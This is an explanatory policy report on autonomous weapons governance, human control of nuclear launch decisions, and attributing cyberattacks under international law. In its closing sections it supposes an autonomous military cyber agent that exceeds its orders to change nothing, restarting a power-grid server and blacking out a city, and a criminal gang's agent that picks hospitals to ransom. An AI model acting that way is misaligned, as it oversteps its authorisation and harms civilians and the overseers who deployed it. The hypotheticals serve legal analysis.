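The conference opened on 16 November with three rival plans before it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol drafted within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed taking two years. The United States argued in a paper of 4 November for a non-binding instrument, which states could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

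| Plan | What the experts would produce | Timetable | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | Submit in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | Submit in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

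### What the conference adopted

The parties reached a decision in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, after the deadline for the talks had passed. In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

Over 2027 and 2028 the GGE is to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves its legal form open. The instrument will set out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and which measures would help states comply. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must agree on that recommendation by consensus, so the United States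 or Russia can block it in 2028, just as they could have blocked a treaty mandate in 2026.

The timetable is also tight. The group needed 30 days of meetings to agree on the elements and has 20, starting on 1 March 2027, to turn them into a finished instrument. It must also write the text before anyone knows whether the instrument will be legally binding, which makes compromise harder. A government may accept strong language in a voluntary guide that it would refuse in a treaty, but if it fears the guide will become a treaty, it has reason to weaken the wording.

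The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the decision "watered-down". Moving from a list of elements to a full text with a date attached is some progress. Before the conference, however, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol, calling it a waste of resources. Panama had suggested that a group without a negotiating mandate should meet for no more than five days. Supporters of a treaty accepted ten days of meetings a year without a promise that they would lead to a treaty.

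The conference also failed to adopt its agenda and rules of procedure, and dropped the opening part of its final declaration. The final document does not name who objected, but Jurist reports that Russia raised procedural objections during the week. Delegates who could not agree on an agenda will not easily agree on a binding protocol within two years.

### What each side wants

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons under human supervision and within limits on targets, area, time and scale. In its August 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, it urged states to start negotiating these rules as a new protocol. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has also called for both bans.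 Stop Killer Robots seeks much the same rules and would require meaningful human control of every autonomous weapon not banned.

The United States and Russia both resist new binding rules, but their aims differ. At the September meeting, the American delegate asked for more sessions, expert subgroups on legal and technical problems, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to autonomous weapons. Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, argued that such weapons could reduce harm, and held that each state should choose its own form of human control.

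| | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding protocol | Binding treaty | Non-binding instrument | Existing law, with further talks |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | Ban | No special ban | No special ban |
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban | Ban | Apply existing law | Apply existing law |
| Other autonomous weapons | Limits and supervision | Meaningful human control | Agreed measures and shared practice | Each state decides |

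In practice, the ICRC's rules would differ most from the American or Russian approach before a war. If the Zaporizhzhia petrol station was a civilian site, attacking it was already unlawful, whether a person or a machine chose the propane tank. The ICRC's rules would also have made it unlawful to send a weapon to search there for a target of that kind, and a state bound by them could not have planned its arsenal around such weapons. Under the American or Russian approach, lawyers would still have to judge each use under general principles, usually after it had killed people.

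A ban on targeting people, however, would not cover weapons that attack crewed equipment, such as tanks or the radars that the Ardanian major's weapon targets. The ICRC's proposal therefore protects a soldier on foot from selection by a machine but not a soldier inside a vehicle. This distinction makes sense as a way to protect civilians, because sensors confuse them with infantry more easily than with tanks, but it is harder to defend on grounds of dignity.

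The ban on unpredictable weapons would also be hard to enforce. Every weapon is somewhat unpredictable, so unless the protocol set a testing standard, each government would certify its own weapons as predictable enough. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ban had wide support in the GGE but was dropped from the final text.

China's position is compatible with either camp. In a 2022 paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose defining features include operating without human intervention at any stage, being impossible to stop, killing indiscriminately and evolving on their own beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all those features to be banned, the ban would not cover almost any drone that can be switched off. In September 2026 China welcomed the elements and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, then abstained in October. This keeps it out of the small group that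 votes against rules, but does not commit it to any limit on weapons it is likely to build.

### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters could negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote. Without a veto, the drafters could include the two bans in plain language and finish within a year or two. Article 8 of the CCW, which Panama suggested exploring, lets a majority call a conference on a new protocol, but adopting one would probably still need consensus.

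The mine ban shows that a treaty can influence states outside it. The United States never joined, yet it stopped exporting anti-personnel mines and for years restricted their use. Banks and manufacturers may also avoid a weapon that most governments have outlawed. An autonomous weapons treaty could bind countries that make components or buy finished drones, even if the countries with the largest armies stayed out.

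But states may leave a ban when a dangerous neighbour has not joined it. In 2024 the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia, and the last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be under more strain, because secret cheating and false accusations would both be easier. A mine is recognisable, and investigators can identify one after it explodes, but a drone that chooses its own target can look exactly like one with a remote pilot, and a software update can turn one into the other.

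States are also less keen to leave the CCW than the October vote suggests. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere. South Korea and India also opposed splitting the work between forums. 日本時事新聞, arguing from Japan's national interest, notes that a protocol without Russia, North Korea, China and the United States would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Japan would decide for itself whether to join, but a government under threat might well decide not to.

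An outside treaty would therefore do little about the weapons most likely to appear in a war between major powers. It would have more effect on countries that have not yet bought any, and it could set a standard for others to meet later. Its best immediate use may be as a threat. If governments prepared one in public and set the GGE's 2028 report as their deadline, Washington and Moscow would have to compromise on a text they could influence or let others write one without them. The threat would work only if enough states were willing to carry it out, and South Africa's hesitation casts doubt on that.

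### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can also restrict how armies use their products, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute over such restrictions. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its model Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon later asked AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their systems. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might one day be important for defence.

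The Pentagon denied that it planned either use, but it objected to a contractor deciding what the armed forces could lawfully do. There is a democratic argument for its position, because voters can remove a president but have no such power over a software company. The two sides also disagreed on substance. American law and policy do not ban autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" would have permitted what Anthropic wanted to exclude.

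On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours. It bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the Directive requires only "appropriate" judgment, this condition may exclude very little. OpenAI pointed out that the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so loosening the Directive later should not weaken this condition. It also noted that it supplies its models only through the cloud, which makes them hard to install in a drone with no radio link.

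Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March, a federal judge in California suspended Trump's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Anthropic could keep working with civilian agencies but remained excluded from Pentagon contracts. As of April 2026, neither case had been finally decided, and later rulings or a settlement may have changed the situation.

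Whatever the courts decide, a supplier's refusal has limited effect while another supplier is ready to take the contract. A company also sees little of what happens on classified networks, and once an army has a copy of an open model, the developer cannot withdraw it. Anthropic's two exceptions did not cover decision support, so a commander could have used Claude to help compile a list of targets and approved it in a minute without breaching them. Russia did not need Nvidia's permission to install the company's computers in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia.

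## Human authorisation of nuclear weapons and the US–China pledges

Governments disagree on rules for drones but have come much closer to agreeing that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists all five, along with India and Pakistan, as having endorsed some version of this idea, but does not list Israel or North Korea. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system, though "automatic" may only mean that officers would carry out standing orders.

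Human authorisation is easier to require for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. An army at war may attack hundreds of targets a day, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so insisting on a leader's decision doesn't slow down ordinary fighting. A mistake could also destroy both sides. Countries lose little by promising to keep humans in control, because missile submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate hours or days later, and few presidents want to give up the power to decide.

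In 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping jointly stated that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, acknowledged that neither country had been about to hand its weapons over to AI, and called human control of the decision "a good place to start" (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). The value of such a promise depends largely on whether it also covers the steps that lead up to the decision.

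### From sensor to order

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take less than half that. American satellites would detect the heat of the rocket, and radars would later pick up the missile. Officers at a warning centre would judge whether the signals meant an attack. Advisers would then brief the president on what the missiles were likely to hit and how the country could respond. The president, who needs nobody's consent to order a launch, might have less than ten minutes to decide. Any order would go out with codes to prove it was genuine, and crews would then launch the weapons.

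A president can keep the decision to use nuclear weapons and still have little control over it, because everything he knows about the attack comes from the warning and the briefing. Suppose that on any day of a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. Over ten million such days, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real, even though an adviser could truthfully call the system 99% reliable.

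Suppose a second sensor must confirm each alarm, and it has the same error rates but fails for different reasons. About 980 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so 99% would be real. This is why the United States looks for confirmation from both satellites and radars. The Pentagon hopes to buy software that merges all the sensor data into one picture. This could weaken that protection if a single fault affected how it processed both sources, and a president who saw only the merged picture could not detect the fault.

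AI could also affect the briefing, by estimating casualties or ranking the possible responses. In the tests described earlier, language models sometimes gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question. This inconsistency makes them poorly suited to advising someone who has ten minutes to decide. Yet armed forces want AI for this kind of work. Yuan (2026), in a policy brief on Chinese views of military AI, describes AI as a core support for producing information used in decisions, though that passage concerns the battlefield in general.

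### The written commitments

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest commitment, in a joint working paper for the NPT review conference of August 2022. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing ...". The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and advice that precede a decision. The promise still allows AI in those steps, and each government decides for itself which actions are "critical".

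The Trump administration restated the American policy in May 2026, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The new wording omits the Biden administration's reference to "all actions critical to" those decisions, so although it sounds firmer, one officer somewhere in the warning process might be enough to satisfy it.

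China was slower to make a pledge. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) suggests that, because the United States had already committed itself, China may have suspected it was being coaxed into a promise that required nothing new of the Americans. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of unofficial talks between experts, which Brookings ran with Tsinghua University in Beijing, helped bring about the pledge.

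In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed a one-sentence pledge affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted by Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The pledge covers only that decision, which RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes from the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the wider network that carries warnings to leaders and orders to crews. That omission matters more if China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, as the Pentagon believes.

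The U.S. Congress' defence act for 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) makes it national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the working of the weapons, checks that orders are genuine, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons, which means that someone must physically act before a weapon is launched. The section sets no penalty and requires no reports.

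The same section supports using AI in early-warning networks and planning, provided that "particular care" is taken with security. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, presents this as a strength because better warning could improve human decisions. That may be true, but Congress did not require a human to check the warnings. Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would go further in one respect. According to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), it would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

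| Step | AI's possible role | Human role required by the 2022 paper? | By the Biden–Xi statement? | By Section 1638? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Spotting a rocket's heat in satellite data | If "critical" | No | No |
| Judging the warning | Telling an attack from a fault | Probably | No | No |
| Advising the leader | Ranking responses, estimating deaths | Probably | No | No |
| Deciding | Choosing whether to strike | Yes | Yes | Assumes that the president decides |
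| Carrying out the order | Checking codes, launching | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Russia did not join any of these texts. In its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, it stated that people have "a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons, under the strict oversight of its top military and political leaders, according to an unofficial machine translation published by the Arms Control Association. This describes what Russia says it already does, and people could have a "decisive" role while machines still do a great deal. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. Russia has a point about the vagueness, but "a decisive role" is no clearer.

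### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. They gave the warning their highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he didn't trust the new satellite system, and that the radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

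Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported an attack, the Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and they might well have waited for radar confirmation. Accounts in which he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war therefore go beyond the evidence. But he did spare the leaders from having to decide within minutes at a very tense time, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner.

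The Biden–Xi statement would not have helped that night. If a program had done Petrov's job and passed on the alarm, a human would still have decided whether to fire, as the statement requires, but with worse information. The 2022 commitment seems to require a person in Petrov's place. But Petrov thought some of his colleagues would simply have confirmed the computer's rating, which would also have met the commitment.

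Better software might have recognised the reflections, but engineers would have needed examples of them, and the system had not been running long enough to collect many. Recognising a real attack is harder still, because there are no recordings of nuclear missile attacks on the United States or Russia from which a program could learn. Developers have to rely on simulations, which contain only the errors and tricks that someone has thought of. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that keeping a human in the loop is not enough to manage the risks of AI in nuclear command. Petrov's case supports them, because he also needed a second source to check and had to feel able to contradict the computer.

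### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, in case an American strike killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former officers who worked on it, such as Valery Yarynich, and some details remain disputed. Once the leadership switched the system on in a crisis, sensors monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, tremors and radiation, while other equipment checked for contact with the General Staff. If there had been explosions and contact had been lost, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles.

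According to Yarynich, the designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership rejected it. The version they built arguably complies with the Biden–Xi wording, because people in the bunker make the final decision. Yet those people would have almost no information except the machine's output. They would also be junior officers acting after their leaders had died, which is hard to reconcile with Russia's assurance about oversight at the highest level. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty.

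A leader who switched on a fully automatic version of Perimeter could claim to have made the decision in advance, much as a commander might claim that launching a self-targeting drone authorised everything it hit. To clearly rule out a doomsday machine, a nuclear pledge therefore needs to state that a person must decide after the attack has begun. It should also cover every kind of automation, because a ban on "AI" launching weapons might not apply to a system like Perimeter, which dates from the 1980s and needed no AI.

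A serious argument for Perimeter is that a leader who knows retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. In Petrov's situation, that could have allowed time to wait for the radars. Banning such systems outright might therefore make a leader quicker to launch. Submarines offer the same reassurance with less danger of a false trigger, but a country that doubts its submarines will survive may not consider them enough.

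### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

The existing pledges are narrow, but their wording is public. On 20 November 2026, the day after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much broader agreement whose wording is not public. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes his CNBC interview, in which he used "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

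Bessent gave several versions of the agreement. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He later said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version is much broader. It would cover the Ardanian drone that fired on a road crew without approval, even though nobody would call one shot at a truck a major operation.

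"Involved" is also weaker than "in control". If it means that a person must approve each target, the Pentagon would have to rewrite Directive 3000.09, which allows weapons to select targets themselves. If it means only that a commander must have deployed the weapon, almost nothing would change. Bessent runs the Treasury and was describing the achievements of a presidential trip on television, so his exact wording may not mean much.

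The official Chinese account of the meeting contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He did not mention military decisions, and the remark appears as his own view. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account says Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The only agreement it records between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for their relationship. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) had already quoted Xi's phrase in reporting on the leaders' September talks in Washington.

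No written statement released after the Shenzhen talks mentions an agreement on military AI. Bessent may still be right, because officials leave out some of what leaders say in private. But the two governments had published understandings on AI only two months before. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and even the lease of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta, so a promise about when machines may start a battle would surely have been included too. Most likely, both leaders endorsed human control in general terms and Bessent gave it a more specific military meaning. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

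To turn it into a rule, the two governments would have to settle at least these points in writing, in matching English and Chinese texts:

- Which actions need a human decision: every attack, every attack likely to kill people, or only "major" operations, and if so, what makes one major. The text should also say whether cyberattacks count.
- What the human must do. "Approve this target before the attack" is a rule that officers can follow, whereas "be involved" is not.
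- Who may decide, and who takes over if that person is dead or out of contact.
- Whether an officer may switch on automatic defences in advance, and within what limits.
- Which warnings and advice a person must check before a leader acts on them, and against what independent evidence.
- Which organisations the rule binds, including intelligence agencies and contractors, and from what date.
- What each government must tell the other if a weapon acts without the required approval.

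The nuclear part would be the easiest to write. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) proposes that nuclear-armed states identify the specific AI features they find destabilising, which is more practical than looking for another general phrase. The United States and China could start with software that relies on a single kind of sensor to report an attack. For conventional weapons, they could first address attacks on each other's territory, ships, aircraft and satellites, and leave aside how either fights anyone else. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least write down Bessent's sentence and find out whether they both agree with it.

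## What it means to attribute a cyberattack

Rules about who may order an attack are of little use to a country that cannot tell who attacked it. After the blackout in Ardania's capital, everyone asks who did it, but they mean different things. Engineers want to know which machines delivered the hostile code, and intelligence officers want to know which people controlled them. Lawyers ask whether any state is legally responsible for what those people did, and ministers must decide whether to accuse anyone in public.

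Attributing a cyberattack involves several questions, and investigators may answer one without being able to answer the next. Engineers may trace the code to a server in a third country, and police may find that a criminal gang rented it, but the gang could have been working for Belmark or for itself. If Ardania knows which only because it has a spy in the gang, its ministers may prefer to say nothing in order to protect the spy.

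Doubt also accumulates from one step to the next. Suppose investigators are 95% sure which servers delivered the code. If they are right, they are 85% sure that a certain gang was using the servers, and if it was the gang, they are 70% sure that it was acting on Belmark's orders. The chance that all three findings are correct is only about 57%. If an adviser told the president that investigators had traced the attack "with 95% confidence", that figure would be correct only for the servers. More direct evidence, such as a recording of a Belmark general giving the order, can link Belmark to the attack without these steps.

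### Evidence and degrees of confidence

Investigators usually start with the servers, internet addresses and domain names the attackers used. Attackers rarely work from their own computers, but they may reuse a rented server or pay for two with the same account, which links one break-in to another. The attackers' code may share unusual routines with an older program or contain comments in a particular language. Timing can also help, because intruders who are active from nine to five in a country's time zone and stop for its public holidays probably have office jobs there. Intelligence services may add evidence that the victim's engineers could not find, such as intercepted messages.

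Most of these clues link several attacks to the same group without identifying its members, and attackers can fake many of the clues. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan therefore argue that investigators and officials attribute an attack by reducing uncertainty at three levels, rather than by solving or failing to solve a technical problem. At the tactical level, they work out how the intrusion happened. At the operational level, they ask what the attackers were doing and what kind of organisation could have done it. At the strategic level, leaders judge who was responsible, why, and what to do about it.

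Findings at one level give investigators new questions at the others. If the intruders ignored bank details and copied only military contracts, for instance, investigators have reason to look for a government customer. Rid and Buchanan conclude that "attribution is what states make of it", because the quality of an attribution depends partly on the time, skill and political will a government devotes to it. This view suits a minister choosing between a private complaint and an air strike, who can demand more certainty for the strike, but it fits the law less well, because a state is either responsible for an act or not.

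AI weakens some of the clues usually used to identify attackers. Software that works around the clock doesn't reveal its operators' working hours, and a language model can write new code for every target, with comments in any language. But attackers who use a commercial model also create new evidence, because the company that runs it may hold their account details, payment records and instructions. If they run an open model on their own machines, there is no outside company to hold such records.

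### When an act belongs to a state

The main legal rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, so attributing a cyberattack to a state does not by itself show that the state broke international law.

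Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies. Article 5 extends this to bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs prisons, when they act in that capacity. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even if the organ or body exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions.

Article 8 covers people outside the government who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Instructions are the simpler case. If a Belmark colonel tells a gang to black out Ardania's capital and the gang does so, the blackout is Belmark's act.

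Lawyers disagree about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for its acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered American support for the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It held that helping to finance, organise and equip the rebels, select their targets and plan their operations did not by itself make the United States responsible for their abuses. Responsibility required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the Tadić case, under which "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. The ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007.

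The choice of test matters for cyberattacks because a government can give hackers money, tools and protection without directing any particular break-in. Under the strict test, such a government escapes responsibility, while under the looser one it could be held responsible for attacks it knew nothing about. The looser test also fits hackers poorly, because the tribunal had in mind groups with a military hierarchy, and hackers may be just a few people in a chat room.

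Article 11 applies when a state acknowledges conduct and adopts it as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it. The ICJ found that this turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state, although the court had not attributed the original seizure to Iran. Praise alone is not enough, so Belmark's president could call the gang patriots without making Belmark responsible. But if the president announced that the power would stay off until Ardania left the disputed border, Belmark would probably have adopted the attack.

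Even if none of these articles applies, a state may have breached a duty of its own. In a 1949 judgment about mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about what this requires online. If Belmark breached this duty, it would be responsible for failing to stop the gang, not for the blackout itself.

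### How much proof is enough

No rule sets a single standard of proof for attributing a cyberattack. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. The court was also hard to satisfy in an earlier case, in which the United States argued that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship in 1988. Other mines in the same field had serial numbers matching those of mines on a captured Iranian ship, but in 2003 the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Matching code in two pieces of malware seems to be weaker evidence than matching serial numbers, since anyone can copy code.

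Governments claim more freedom when they attribute attacks themselves. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that a state must act reasonably in the circumstances when it draws conclusions about an attack, but has no legal duty to publish its evidence before responding. In 2018 Britain's attorney general also denied any duty to publish. Officials have good reasons for this, because the evidence may reveal a spy or a network the state has hacked. But a reasonableness standard gives the accused state little protection if nobody else can see the accuser's evidence.

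A state may respond to a breach of international law with a countermeasure, which is a normally unlawful step, short of force, meant to make the other state comply. If it has blamed the wrong state, the countermeasure is itself a wrongful act. Ardania would therefore be unwise to disable Belmark's networks on a 57% chance that Belmark was responsible, although it could reasonably ask Belmark for an explanation.

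A public accusation often leads to no legal case. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and other countries blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malware that had spread around the world the previous June. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. American prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers in 2020, but Russia has paid no compensation. The paper examines eleven operations that governments have attributed to states and finds that the technical attribution was comparatively strong, but legal consequences and compensation were almost absent. Identifying the culprit may still help defenders and allies, but it has done little for the victims in these cases.

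### A military agent that exceeds its orders

Suppose Belmark's military cyber command sends an autonomous agent into Ardania's power grid to copy maintenance plans, with orders to change nothing. The agent finds a locked control server and restarts it to get in, which blacks out the capital. Belmark says the software made the decision, so the blackout was not an act of the state.

Article 4 is a strong answer to this excuse. The cyber command is an organ of the state, and it chose to deploy the agent. As Nayak and colleagues argue, the state is responsible for an organ's conduct whether a person or a machine carried out the action. The law could not shift the blame to software, because software is not a person. The fact that the agent broke its instructions does not help Belmark either, because Article 7 already holds a state responsible when an officer does the same. If the rule were different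 for software, governments could avoid responsibility by replacing officers with programs.

A treaty could accidentally weaken this rule. Nayak and colleagues propose a clause that makes a state responsible for harm its agent causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". The clause excuses the state if the agent acted outside its programmed limits and had scored well enough, before deployment, on a measure of human control devised by Nayak and colleagues. Belmark could then argue that restarting the server was outside the agent's limits, which would be no defence under Article 7. Any new treaty should at least state that the existing articles still apply.

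Article 4 still leaves open whether Belmark broke a rule, and which one. The most serious candidate is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids the use of force. A growing number of states accept that a cyber operation can count as force if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack, so a long blackout might qualify. The harder question is whether a state can use force by accident. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, finds that most legal writers on the subject require intent, and distinguishes three versions of that requirement:

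- **Specific intent.** The state must mean to use force against a particular target and hit that target.
- **Hostile intent.** It must mean to use force against a particular state, but may hit the wrong target there.
- **General intent.** It must mean to use force against someone, and is responsible wherever the damage occurs.

Buchan himself holds that Article 2(4) requires no intent. The table shows how each view applies to three versions of the case. "Yes" means that Belmark used force unlawfully, if the damage was serious enough and Belmark caused it.

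| Belmark's order and the result | Specific intent | Hostile intent | General intent | No intent required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable an Ardanian radar; the agent disables an Ardanian hospital | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disable an Ardanian radar; the agent disables a hospital in a third country | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copy Ardanian files; the agent blacks out the capital | No | No | No | Yes |

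Writers who favour requiring hostile intent for a breach of the ban on force, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, often cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on outdated maps. China protested that the bombing violated its sovereignty and diplomatic law, but did not specifically accuse the United States of breaching the ban. Buchan points out that China also called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it breached the Charter. He thinks they must have meant Article 2(4). That is plausible, but it relies on inferring what three governments meant from general words of protest.

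Iran's case over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down suggests a middle position. Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate, but argued that even a mistaken identification would have been grossly negligent and no less unlawful. Under a negligence rule, Belmark's responsibility would depend on whether it had tested its agent properly. This seems fair to careful states, but the victim would have to prove what happened inside a foreign military laboratory. Buchan rejects the requirement partly for that reason.

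His stronger evidence comes from the views many states have recently published on how the law applies to cyber operations. He finds no state that makes intent or negligence a condition for a breach of Article 2(4). Australia and New Zealand take into account effects that are "intended or reasonably expected". Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, similarly argues that a state lawfully defending itself uses force unlawfully if the damage accidentally spreads to a third country's networks.

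Buchan relies on causation to keep this rule from being too harsh, since a state would answer only for damage it caused. But if causation depends on what a reasonable state would have expected, Belmark could say that nobody foresaw the restart. Ardania's best reply is that such software is well known to be unpredictable, so anyone who releases it into a power grid should expect that it may break something.

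Even if Ardania won the legal argument, it would still have to decide how to respond. An accidental blackout is a much weaker reason for retaliation than one that Belmark's generals ordered, but Article 4 attributes both to Belmark in the same way. Belmark could show that the blackout was an accident by handing over the agent's orders and logs, but that would reveal its spying and its methods, and Ardania might suspect that the records were forged. All of this assumes that Ardania knows whose agent it was. If Belmark denies that the agent was its own, Ardania must establish that it was before relying on Article 4.

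### A criminal group using a commercial model

A gang in Belmark now uses an American company's AI model to break into Ardanian hospitals and hold their records to ransom. If a Belmark intelligence officer tells the gang which hospitals to attack, the attacks are attributable to Belmark under Article 8. If Belmark merely tolerates the gang, they are not, though Belmark may have breached its duty not to let others misuse its territory. The United States is not responsible just because the model's developer is American.

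Attribution is harder when the order is vague. Suppose the officer pays the gang to "make trouble for Ardania", the gang gives its agent a similar goal, and the agent chooses the hospitals. Nobody in Belmark's government instructed anyone to attack a hospital, and the officer did not control the operation. Under the commentary to the Articles, the question is whether unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it, and attacking hospitals might well count as incidental to making trouble. But under the same commentary, a state that gives outsiders lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Belmark would therefore have a better defence if it hired a gang than if it used its own cyber command, even if both ran the same software.

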